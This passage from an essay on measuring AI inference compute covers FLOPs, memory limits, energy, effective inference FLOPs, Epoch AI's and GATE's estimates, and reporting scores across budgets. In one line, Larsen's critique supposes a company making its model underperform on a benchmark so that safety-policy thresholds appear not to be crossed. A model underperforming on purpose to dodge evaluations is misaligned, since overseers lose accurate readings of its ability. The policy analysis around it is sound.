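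That total is also hard to check. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could inflate it by reporting tokens that the model never generated or by making the model generate text that doesn't contribute to the answer. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted auditor check the hidden tokens using digital fingerprints, and reports detecting up to 94.7% of inflated counts in experiments. Neither paper is evidence that any particular provider overcharges. For efficiency research, the practical problem is that the number comes from the company whose model is under test.

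Input tokens add another uncertainty. At maximum effort, for example, GPT-6 Astra read about 31 tokens for every token it wrote. The model skips nearly all of the work for input already in the cache, although new tokens still have to attend to it. A FLOPs count for a system that rereads long documents or its own earlier steps therefore has to separate cached input from new input.

Defenders of FLOPs can reply that this objection applies to companies' secrecy, not to the unit. A developer could publish its FLOPs per query without revealing the model's size, since a small model with long answers and a large one with short answers can produce the same figure. For open-weight models, anyone can calculate the figure. Even for these models, FLOPs described as "actual" are usually calculated rather than measured. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) also estimates them from the model's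 architecture, because hardware counters can be imprecise.

### Generation often waits for memory

A more basic objection is that reading memory often takes longer than doing the arithmetic. Suppose one person runs the 8B model on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Stored as two-byte numbers, the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them from memory for every token it generates. At the H100's peak memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 4.8 milliseconds. The chip can perform nearly 1,000 trillion FLOPs per second, so the 15 billion FLOPs for that token take only about 0.015 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

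Reading the prompt depends much less on memory speed than generating text does. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3 needs about 100 times as much data from memory per FLOP when it generates text as when it reads a prompt. The hardware model in Janapa Reddi's *MLSYS·IM* (2026) estimates reading time as FLOPs divided by the chip's speed, and generation time as the size of the weights divided by memory speed. For Llama 3 8B with a single user, it predicts that 10% faster memory would cut response time by 8.8%, while 10% more FLOPs per second would make no difference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls today's chips, which emphasize FLOPs per second, a mismatch for generating text.

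Estimating time per token from memory speed alone isn't reliable either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user generation on four Nvidia chips. On an H100 with a context of 2,048 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B took 3.3 times as long per token as this estimate. The ratio rose to 4.8 with a context of 16,384 tokens. On the much slower L4, it was only 1.3 at 2,048 tokens.

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found that with small inputs, a GPU can spend more time waiting for instructions from the software than doing arithmetic. In that situation, researchers could double the width of BERT, an earlier language model, without making it slower, even though it performed many more operations.

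The main reply to the memory objection is batching. Commercial services process many requests together, so reading the weights once produces a token for each request. With 64 requests, the 16 gigabytes in the example serve 64 tokens. The feed-forward part accounts for most of the FLOPs in the 8B example, and at large batch sizes its speed is again limited by arithmetic, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Attention over the context is still limited by memory, because each request has its own cache of keys and values that the chip has to read separately. Batching therefore makes FLOPs a better guide to running time for short answers, but helps much less for the long chains of thought that made people want a new measure.

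Elapsed time can also matter in its own right. Eight parallel attempts of 2,000 tokens use nearly the same number of FLOPs as one attempt of 16,000, but the user waits about eight times as long for the single attempt. Speculative sampling delivers the answer sooner even though it adds FLOPs, both for the small drafting model and for drafted tokens that the large model rejects.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, measured their budget in elapsed time for this reason. They ran 64 parallel attempts with a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems and let the attempts share intermediate findings. Two sharing schedules generated almost the same number of tokens, 1.52 and 1.54 million, but took 482 and 395 seconds.

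### FLOPs and energy

A measure of the work a model does should track the electricity it uses, and FLOPs do, as a first approximation. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of output tokens and nearly in proportion to parameter count, the two factors in the FLOPs formula.

Larger studies under more realistic loads found big departures from the ratios that the FLOPs formula or the 2N rule would give. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models, including image and video generators, on Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measured 86 versions of open-weight language models on six kinds of fully loaded hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports similar tests on a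 smaller scale. The table compares some of their measurements with those ratios.

| Comparison | Ratio of FLOPs | Ratio of measured energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, long reasoning against ordinary chat, per response | about 12 | 23 (Chung and colleagues) |
| Dense 32B against dense 8B, per token | 4 | 2.7 to 3.0 (Verma) |
| Dense Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 30B-A3B, per token | about 10 | 3.6 (Chung and colleagues) |
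| Same model, one request at a time against 64, per token | 1 | 43 to 47 (Verma) |
| Same model, 8-bit against 16-bit weights | 1 | 0.73 (Yang and Armour) |

In the first row, Qwen 3 32B wrote 627 tokens per response in chat and 7,035 when solving problems, about 11 times as many. Attention over the longer context would raise the ratio of FLOPs to about 12 in a model laid out like the 8B example. Energy per response rose 23-fold because each long response keeps a large cache in memory, so the chip could serve only 128 requests at once instead of 512, and each token accounted for a larger share of the chip's power. The ratio of FLOPs therefore understated the increase in energy by about half.

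Yang and Armour saw the same effect within single responses. When four models generated up to 128,000 tokens, the last tokens used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. The formula also predicts an increase, but the fall in the number of simultaneous requests adds to it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that longer outputs can lower the energy per token by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens. The results probably differ because of load. Longer outputs lower the energy per token when a chip has spare memory, but a chip with full memory can't accept more requests.

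A mixture-of-experts model can do less arithmetic per token than a dense model and still use more energy. Qwen 3 235B-A22B has 22 billion active parameters, so by the 2N rule it does about two-thirds as much arithmetic per token as the dense 32B model. Chung and colleagues found that it used more energy per token, because its 235 billion weights don't fit in one GPU's memory, so it needs several. The FLOPs count leaves out total parameters, which affect energy use here by determining how many chips have to run.

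Rounding a model's weights changes how much energy it uses but not how many operations it performs, and whether energy use rises or falls depends on the load. Across 28 pairs of models that Yang and Armour tested under full load, the 8-bit versions used about a quarter less energy and their scores barely changed. When Chung and colleagues served only 8 to 16 requests at a time, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by 13% to 56%.

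Neither study directly tested how well FLOPs predict which model uses less energy. Yang and Armour tested token count and active parameters separately. Ranking models by token count put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order, and the correlation between token count and energy was 0.70 to 0.79. For active parameters, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.52. Multiplying the two to estimate FLOPs should do better than using either alone, since they vary for different reasons. FLOPs might still leave much of the difference in energy unexplained. In one of Yang and Armour's examples, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but the larger model used 23 times as much energy. Going by the sizes in their names, FLOPs would account for about a sixfold difference.

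Cost is an even less direct measure of the computation a model performs. Yang and Armour estimate that matching the output of one workstation GPU costs $24,000 to $34,000 in hardware but only $500 to $1,700 a year in electricity, so the cost of running a model depends heavily on how long it occupies the chips. Prices also reflect the seller's margin and strategy.

### Where FLOPs are the better unit

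Unlike FLOPs, time and energy depend on how someone runs a model as well as on the model itself. Kaiser and colleagues recorded the GPU-hours their own tests took. GLM-Z1-32B and Qwen3-32B are the same size and wrote answers of similar length (3,980 and 4,383 tokens on average), yet the same 14,000 puzzles took 1,695 GPU-hours for GLM and 331 for Qwen. A 1.5-billion-parameter model took 1,729 GPU-hours and a 70-billion-parameter model only 261, although by the 2N rule the larger model performed about 15 times as many operations. Differences like these reflect how fully each job used its chips, so judging the models' efficiency by GPU-hours would mostly mean judging the setup. Across the 15 models, ranking by correct answers per GPU-hour had a correlation of only 0.33 with ranking by correct answers per token.

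FLOPs are also more practical for comparing models from different years or laboratories. A researcher can calculate them from a published architecture and token counts, without access to the original hardware, and the result doesn't depend on the chip. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 typically used 35% less energy than the H100 for the same language model at a matched response speed. A researcher who compared energy measured on an H100 in 2024 with energy measured on a B200 in 2026 would wrongly attribute that reduction to the newer model.

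Yang and Armour provide some evidence against this argument. They ran the same models on four kinds of hardware and got nearly the same energy ranking on each, with correlations of 0.99, even though total energy use differed by up to a factor of four. Careful energy measurements may therefore carry over between machines better than expected. But Yang and Armour ran every machine at full load with the same software, and they couldn't afford to test open-weight models above 400 billion parameters. Calculating FLOPs for a larger model requires only its architecture and its token counts, which a researcher can get from any company that hosts it.

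FLOPs suit research on whether a new design or training method gets more out of each operation, provided that the weights are open and the count covers every token. A company deciding which model to host should instead measure energy and response time on its own machines, with its own mix of requests.

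## The case for effective inference FLOPs

Actual FLOPs measure how much computation a system does on a query, but not how well it answers. Two models that each use 100 trillion FLOPs on a science question look equally efficient by that count, even if one answers 45% of such questions correctly and the other 55%. Effective inference FLOPs account for both computation and quality by counting the operations a fixed reference system would need to do equally well. The idea comes from research on training, where it is called "effective compute".

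### Effective compute in training

With better algorithms or better data, a developer can train a model to the same level using less arithmetic. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI models and the computation behind them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the definition is

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs, using methods that need a third as much compute as last year's to reach any given level of performance. The model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in last year's terms.

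Davidson and colleagues introduced the efficiency gain in 2023 as the compute-equivalent gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, write it as C_b / C_e, where C_b is the compute of a baseline model and C_e is the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well. They apply it to the original 2017 Transformer. The best earlier English-to-French translation system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, and the base Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of at least 20.

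When capability is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, a new method moves the curve to the left. If the old and new curves are parallel, the gain is the same at every level of compute and a single number describes it. Most objections to the unit concern cases where the curves aren't parallel.

Distillation causes a separate problem for training compute as a measure. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from and used 3% as much training compute. But its developers could use so little compute only because the larger model already existed. As Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that someone has already reached, and doesn't let a developer go further with the same amount of compute. This matters less for inference, because DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than the larger model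 and so does less arithmetic on every query, regardless of how much compute went into training the larger model.

### No agreed version for inference

Researchers have not settled on a definition of effective inference FLOPs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses effective model size, estimating how large a model a user can run on a fixed budget per token and counting methods such as distillation as if they added parameters. The paper calls the rate of algorithmic progress in inference an open question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also found little systematic work on it in *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*. They used prices to estimate that efficiency rises three- to tenfold a year, but their estimate includes improvements such as quantization and better scheduling that save money without saving FLOPs.

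The phrase also has unrelated meanings. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (Agarwal, Gangrade et al., 2026) compresses Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and reports "EffFLOPs", the number of operations multiplied by a factor for numerical precision: 1 for 32-bit, 0.5 for 16-bit, 0.25 for 8-bit and 0.125 for 4-bit. Removing half or three-quarters of the weights lowers the count further. The measure uses no reference system or score. Its factors are also idealized, because going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers halved the EffFLOPs but cut the measured running time by only about 15%.

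### Building the measure

The most direct way to adapt the training definition to inference is to replace training compute with FLOPs per query. The new definition requires a benchmark, a reference system and the reference's score curve, R(C), which is the best score it can reach with at most C FLOPs per query. R(C) allows for using fewer than C FLOPs because longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, in which case a sensible user would stop earlier.

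A new system that uses C FLOPs per query and scores s is worth as many FLOPs as the reference needs to score s. Dividing that by the FLOPs the new system actually used gives the multiplier:

effective inference FLOPs = R⁻¹(s)

multiplier = R⁻¹(s) / C

Capability density has the same structure, with parameters in place of FLOPs.

In a hypothetical example, the reference model scores 30% at 10¹³ FLOPs per query, 45% at 10¹⁴ and 55% at 10¹⁵, and never exceeds 58%, however much compute it uses. The new model scores 40%, 55% and 65% at the same three compute levels.

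| Actual FLOPs per query | New model's score | FLOPs the reference needs for that score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40% | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 4.6 |
| 10¹⁴ | 55% | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| 10¹⁵ | 65% | never reaches it | undefined |

The first row requires an estimate because nobody measured the reference at exactly 40%. That score is two-thirds of the way from 30% to 45%, so on a logarithmic scale the reference needs 10 to the power 13⅔, or about 4.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Linear interpolation would give 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs and a multiplier of 7. The logarithmic estimate is the better guess, since scores usually rise by similar amounts each time compute grows by the same factor, but with only three measured points, the result depends a lot on the interpolation method.

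The multiplier is undefined at the highest budget, where the new model gains most, because the reference can't reach the new model's scores. It can also be undefined at low budgets. If we make the new model the reference, we can't compute a multiplier for the old model's 30% score until someone runs the new model on less than 10¹³ FLOPs.

Real data show the same pattern of equal scores at unequal budgets. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and looked at the best scorers in each group. To reach 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million inference tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10²⁵. That is a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude (the post gives 1.4, which doesn't match its token counts).

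These figures count tokens, and a model with more training compute usually also does more arithmetic per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so ten times the compute goes with about 3.2 times the parameters. On that assumption, the larger models' multiplier of 14 in tokens would be roughly 14 / 3.2, or 4.5, in FLOPs. The true figure could be quite different, because Ruiloba Portilla also finds that developers increasingly train smaller models than the rule recommends.

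### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

The most cited number of this kind for reasoning models measures a gain in training compute. About a year after OpenAI released o1, Epoch AI asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

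The researchers plotted the GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute, which gave a ratio of about 9. They repeated the calculation with two sets of competition mathematics problems and with other OpenAI reasoning models. For Anthropic's models, they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

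The reasoning models' tenfold gain required under 20% more training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but the models also did much more work on each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without its extended thinking mode, and turning that mode on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. The tenfold estimate therefore treats an improvement that comes partly from extra compute on every query as a one-off saving in training compute.

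Epoch AI tried to separate the gains from reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 from each.

Estimating the gain in effective inference FLOPs would instead mean finding how much inference compute GPT-4o would need to match o1. GPT-4o could, for example, use majority voting, but the gains from voting level off, so it might never reach o1's score, and the multiplier would then be undefined. Even if it did, outsiders couldn't finish the calculation, because they don't know how many FLOPs either model uses per token. The claim that reasoning models brought a tenfold gain is therefore about how large a training run the method can replace, and doesn't mean that these models get ten times as much out of each operation.

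Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because each curve rests on few models and some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data. The method also ignores other algorithmic progress between GPT models. The newer models had better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute. It therefore underestimates how much extra compute would be needed to match o1's score, which would bias the estimated gain downwards.

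The result varies by benchmark too. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did no better than comparable non-reasoning models. GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, showed little improvement. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer.

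### The inference multiplier in GATE

Epoch AI uses a similar conversion in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of how AI might automate work. The model needs a single measure of how capable AI systems are, and extra thinking at inference makes a system more capable without any new training. GATE handles this by scaling up training compute:

C_total = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run. The inference multiplier ι (the Greek letter iota) is the factor by which a system increases its compute on a task, and m sets the exchange rate between inference and training. With m = 1, ten times the inference compute is worth ten times the training compute. With m = 2, it takes a hundred times the inference compute to get the same benefit. In GATE's own example, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOPs and run with up to 100 times the usual inference compute counts as

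10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹ FLOPs

The researchers put m between 1 and 2, citing a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson that predates reasoning models. Epoch AI's Claude figures allow a rough check. Extended thinking multiplied output tokens by 10 to 20, which should be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.2 to 4.5 if m = 2, or by 10 to 20 if m = 1. Epoch AI credits longer thinking with a factor of about 3, which fits an m near 2 better, though the inputs are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence.

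GATE also caps ι. Most single techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. Past that point, extra inference doesn't help with a task that is too hard for the model, which requires a larger training run instead. The multiplier also describes the most a system could do, because in GATE the extra compute goes only to tasks that justify its cost.

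The cap matters for proposals to regulate AI by training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that inference could undermine such limits, and Ruiloba Portilla considers an extreme case in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs performs like one trained with 10²⁷. Under GATE's formula, closing that gap would take between a thousand and a million times the inference compute, depending on m. The lower figure may be within the cap, but the higher one almost certainly isn't.

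### The number depends on the benchmark, the scale and the reference

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a general case against effective FLOPs in an Alignment Forum post. He discusses training compute, but his points apply at least as strongly to inference.

His first complaint is that the number changes with the benchmark. Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by perplexity, a form of the loss. Chain-of-thought prompting improves scores on many tasks but not perplexity, so its gain is 1 by perplexity and perhaps 10 by another measure. Larsen expects this to get worse as systems diverge, for example if a new one reasons better than its predecessor but recalls fewer facts. Li's results on obscure questions, where reasoning barely helped, suggest that such a split already exists.

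The multiplier also changes with scale. Larsen imagines an old method whose scores have gone flat, so that switching to a better one could look like a millionfold gain in effective FLOPs even if the real difference in ability is small. In the invented example, suppose the reference needs 10¹⁷ FLOPs to reach 57%, just under its ceiling. The new model gets there with about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, so its multiplier is about 630, compared with 10 at 55%. Nearly all of that 63-fold increase comes from the reference nearing its ceiling.

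Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this effect in training. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They then compared how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a fairly easy loss threshold and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the gap is about 77-fold. Because the gap grows with compute, they treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a constant. A new method that uses C / f(C) FLOPs matches the old method at C FLOPs.

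There is some evidence, though only from one pair of models, that the same thing happens at inference. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at three effort settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much score per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. The two models' curves therefore aren't parallel, so no single multiplier can relate them.

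Gundlach and colleagues found that measured growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on the reference architecture. If a laboratory trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with increasing compute, their algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against dense Transformers. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with scale, so the gain over LSTMs rises as compute grows, even without new algorithms. There is no such growth against dense Transformers because the mixture-of-experts design counts as a constant twofold advantage over them.

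That constant twofold advantage is an assumption from the literature, and it may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers that estimate the mixture-of-experts gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and find that it increases with compute. If so, growth relative to dense Transformers is above zero, but the two rates would still differ, so measured growth would still depend on the reference. Epoch AI has a broader doubt about the LSTM comparison, which extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from very small experiments, so larger tests may change the exact figures a lot.

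The invented inference example has the same problem. A second reference system might score 40% at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, 55% at 10¹⁵ and 65% at 10¹⁶. Against this reference, the new model's multiplier is 10 at all three budgets. Against the first reference, it was 4.6 at the smallest budget, 10 at the middle one and undefined at the largest. The new model's advantage therefore appears to grow with longer reasoning only when it is measured against the first reference.

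Researchers also cannot safely multiply gains they measured separately. Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements that turned an LSTM into a modern Transformer one at a time. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Multiplying the gains from, say, longer reasoning and majority voting would probably overestimate effective inference FLOPs in the same way, because both techniques fix some of the same mistakes.

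Gundlach and colleagues' study does not cover reasoning, and Sanderson and colleagues left out methods that work at inference time. These training studies had a curve to work from, but Forethought concludes that no existing work gives a clean function from FLOPs to gains in performance on real tasks or in the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It suspects that those gains also grow with scale, partly because reinforcement learning on small models levels off much sooner.

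### Stating the conditions, giving a range, or using scores

Larsen's main complaint about how people use the term is that they rarely say which benchmark, scale and date they mean. His examples are early versions of AI companies' safety policies. OpenAI promised to run its safety evaluations after every twofold increase in effective compute but didn't define the term. Anthropic mentioned test-set loss in its definition but didn't specify which methods made up the baseline, at what scale to measure, or how to treat improvements that help on tasks without lowering the loss.

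A defender can fix this part of the problem by stating the conditions. "On GPQA Diamond, at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per query, the new model does as well as the reference does with ten times the compute" is a measurement others can repeat, while "ten times as efficient" is too vague to check. For inference, the statement also has to specify how the reference may use its extra compute, since a model that can only lengthen one chain of thought will have a different curve of accuracy against compute from one that can also take a majority vote over several answers. Gundlach and colleagues likewise say that a meaningful trend in efficiency requires a fixed reference algorithm.

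Stating the conditions doesn't help a reader who cares about some other benchmark or budget, so a researcher can report a range, such as "between 4.6 and 10 at budgets from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and undefined at 10¹⁵, where the reference model cannot match the new one". This is more honest than an average, which would have to leave out the undefined case, where the new model does best. Epoch AI similarly reports a range from 1 to 100 around a central value of 10. A range that wide supports the claim that reasoning was a major advance, but not much more.

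Larsen would mostly replace effective FLOPs with benchmark scores. A safety policy could require thorough testing after every five-point gain on a simple benchmark such as MMLU or GPQA, instead of after "every twofold increase in effective FLOPs". The simple test takes few resources to run, and the rule still makes sense when model designs change. He accepts that companies can game benchmarks more easily than FLOPs. But effective FLOPs depend on a benchmark too, and a company could make its model underperform on that benchmark and claim that its effective compute hadn't increased.

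A commenter on his post asked why not use actual FLOPs, which are much closer to a matter of fact. Larsen replied that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same actual FLOPs could differ widely in ability, and a rule about risk should be based on ability. Effective FLOPs are meant to address this same weakness. His proposal seems right to me for deciding when to test a model, because if the purpose is to notice a change in ability, looking at the score is simpler than converting it into hypothetical operations and back.

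### Forecasting and comparing years

Gains on different benchmarks can't be added together, and there is no clear way to tell whether going from 40% to 55% on one is more progress than going from 70% to 80% on another. Benchmarks also stop registering progress as models approach 100%. Effective FLOPs have no upper limit, and they put spending, hardware and algorithms on one scale. In GATE, the cost of an effective FLOP is 1 / (H × S), where H is the amount of computation a dollar buys and S is the number of effective FLOPs each actual FLOP is worth. A forecaster can project H and S and combine them.

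Forecasters have used training compute this way for years, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and expressed expected algorithmic progress as extra effective compute. Davidson's later model, and then GATE, used the same approach and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The *AI Futures Model* keeps effective compute as its central variable but drops the comparison with the brain. It estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires by extending a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The forecast therefore depends on one benchmark, which the forecasters acknowledge is only a proxy for real ability.

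The unit is also convenient for comparing rates of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a warning sign if automated research plausibly caused much of it. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, giving a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). The choice of reference matters less here because any fixed reference can be used for both years, though one so old that its curve had gone flat would still distort the comparison.

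Comparisons of training efficiency over short periods are unreliable. Epoch AI's best guess is that it improves about 10-fold a year, including data and reasoning training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month of progress, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Differences between the two laboratories explain the gap much better.

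Effective inference FLOPs could be most useful for showing how much of a system's improvement came from better methods and how much came from using more compute. In the invented example, suppose the reference is last year's system, which scored 30% using 10¹³ FLOPs per query, and the new model is this year's, which scored 55% using 10¹⁴. Effective inference FLOPs rose from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, a factor of 100. Actual FLOPs rose by a factor of 10, so the other factor of 10 came from the better model.

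However, that split depends on the order of the two steps. If the developer had switched to the new model first, at the old budget, effective FLOPs would have risen 4.6-fold, and raising the budget tenfold would then have added a factor of about 22. The total is a hundredfold either way, but the new model's share is 4.6 instead of 10 because extra compute raises effective FLOPs more in the new model than in the old one. Both accounts are correct, but anyone who reports only one should state the budget at which they compared the models.

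## The case for reporting scores at many budgets instead of one number

If a comparison between two systems holds only at a certain budget, a developer can publish the whole curve of scores across budgets and let readers pick the budget they care about. Effective inference FLOPs reduce this curve to a single number, which people who favour publishing the curve think is often misleading.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. Longer chains of thought, scaffolds (software that connects a model to tools and manages its steps) and groups of cooperating models all raise scores when they get more compute. Brown proposes plotting performance against compute, and he wants benchmarks and companies' safety policies to account for the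 large budgets that people will realistically use.

In a June 2026 essay with the same title, Brown compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the older GPT-5.4. They looked close when each ran at its maximum budget and far apart at equal budgets. If scores rise with spending, GPT-5.4 must have had the larger maximum budget. Comparing only their top scores would have hidden most of the improvement, because GPT-5.4 closed most of the gap by using more compute.

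Brown came to this subject through poker. According to slides from a 2026 Stanford course, research groups used to compete by building ever larger poker models. In 2015 a program from Carnegie Mellon University lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands, and Brown and his colleagues then turned to planning during play. Similarly, the slides report that the neural network in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, fell short of superhuman play unless the program also searched through possible moves during the game.

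### Tokens, money or time

Plotting scores against budget requires a unit for the budget, and each option has a drawback. Token counts are the easiest to collect, but they make large models look more efficient than they are, because large models do more arithmetic per token. Money allows comparisons among different models and with human workers, but the curve shifts when prices change. Time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and the load, and it doesn't reflect the extra compute used by parallel attempts.

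Token counts are also misleading for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line. At each step the model receives the whole history again and rereads most of it from the cache. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Of 993 million tokens, 94.8% were cached text that the model reread and only 0.36% were output. At the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, counting newly cached text as ordinary input, the output would make up about 16% of the bill and the rereading about 41%.

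Total tokens are therefore a poor proxy for FLOPs. A typical request in this record had 804 new input tokens, 153,355 cached ones and 389 output tokens. If a model laid out like the 8-billion-parameter example above could handle a text this long, each of the 1,193 new and generated tokens would take 15 billion FLOPs for the weights plus about 80 billion for attention over the cached text, or about 114 trillion for the request. Multiplying all 154,548 tokens by 15 billion gives about 2,300 trillion, roughly 20 times too many, while counting only the output tokens gives about 6 trillion, roughly a twentieth of the correct figure.

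Vartziotis and colleagues find a similar pattern in energy. Their model estimates that this request used 11.5 watt-hours, but the estimate would be 0.66 if cached tokens used no energy and 30.1 if they used as much as new ones. The exact figures are uncertain, because they had no measurements from Anthropic's hardware and had checked the model only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a study of agents that do research, avoids the problem by listing cached rereading separately from new tokens, and warns against comparing the two columns as compute consumed.

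For open-weight models, a researcher can convert new input, cached input and output tokens into FLOPs and plot the FLOPs. For closed models, the best available substitute is to publish the three token counts separately so that readers can decide how much to weight each type.

### When one number from the curve is enough

A full curve is hard to fit in a headline, and one number is sometimes enough. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 note for METR lists the options for a single number. It treats an agent's score as a function s(x) of its expenditure x, which can stand for money, tokens or time. The three most common metrics summarize that function in different ways.

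| Metric | Definition | Enough when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x) at one chosen x | Scores flatten at a modest budget | Scores keep rising at high budgets |
| Score at the plateau | s(x) where more spending adds little | The curve flattens at an affordable budget | The curve never flattens |
| Spending at fixed score | Smallest x at which s(x) reaches a target | Each new model cuts the spending for every score by the same factor | The model can't reach the target, or new models improve most at high budgets |

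The invented models from the discussion of effective FLOPs show how comparisons at a fixed budget, at a fixed score and at the plateau differ. The new model scores 10 points higher than the reference at each of the three budgets. It needs a tenth of the reference's compute to score 55%. The reference plateaus at 58%, but the new model's plateau is not yet known because its curve is still rising at the largest budget.

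When scores keep rising with spending, METR's note suggests reporting the slope. On many tasks, the score rises by about the same number of points each time spending grows tenfold, so the slope is also a single number. On others, a power law fits better, and the useful number is the percentage increase in score for each 1% increase in spending.

A buyer can also subtract the cost of each setting from the value of its score. Going from low to max effort on GPT-6 Astra adds 14 points and $4.82 per task, so for someone choosing between only those two settings, max effort is the better choice if a point is worth more than about 34 cents per task.

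Other metrics compare the agent with people. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The newer expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human who spends the same amount. It suits tasks where agents are better value at small budgets and people are better value at large ones. It has no finite value once the agent does better at every budget, and Cunningham expects many comparisons with humans to stop being useful as models improve. The ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score would still work.

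### The AI Security Institute's experiment

Most published scores don't come with enough information to place them on a curve of score against budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined 61 papers, leaderboards and company announcements for the benchmarks used in one of its studies, and 42 of those sources stated no token budget. That study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), measured how the budget affects scores.

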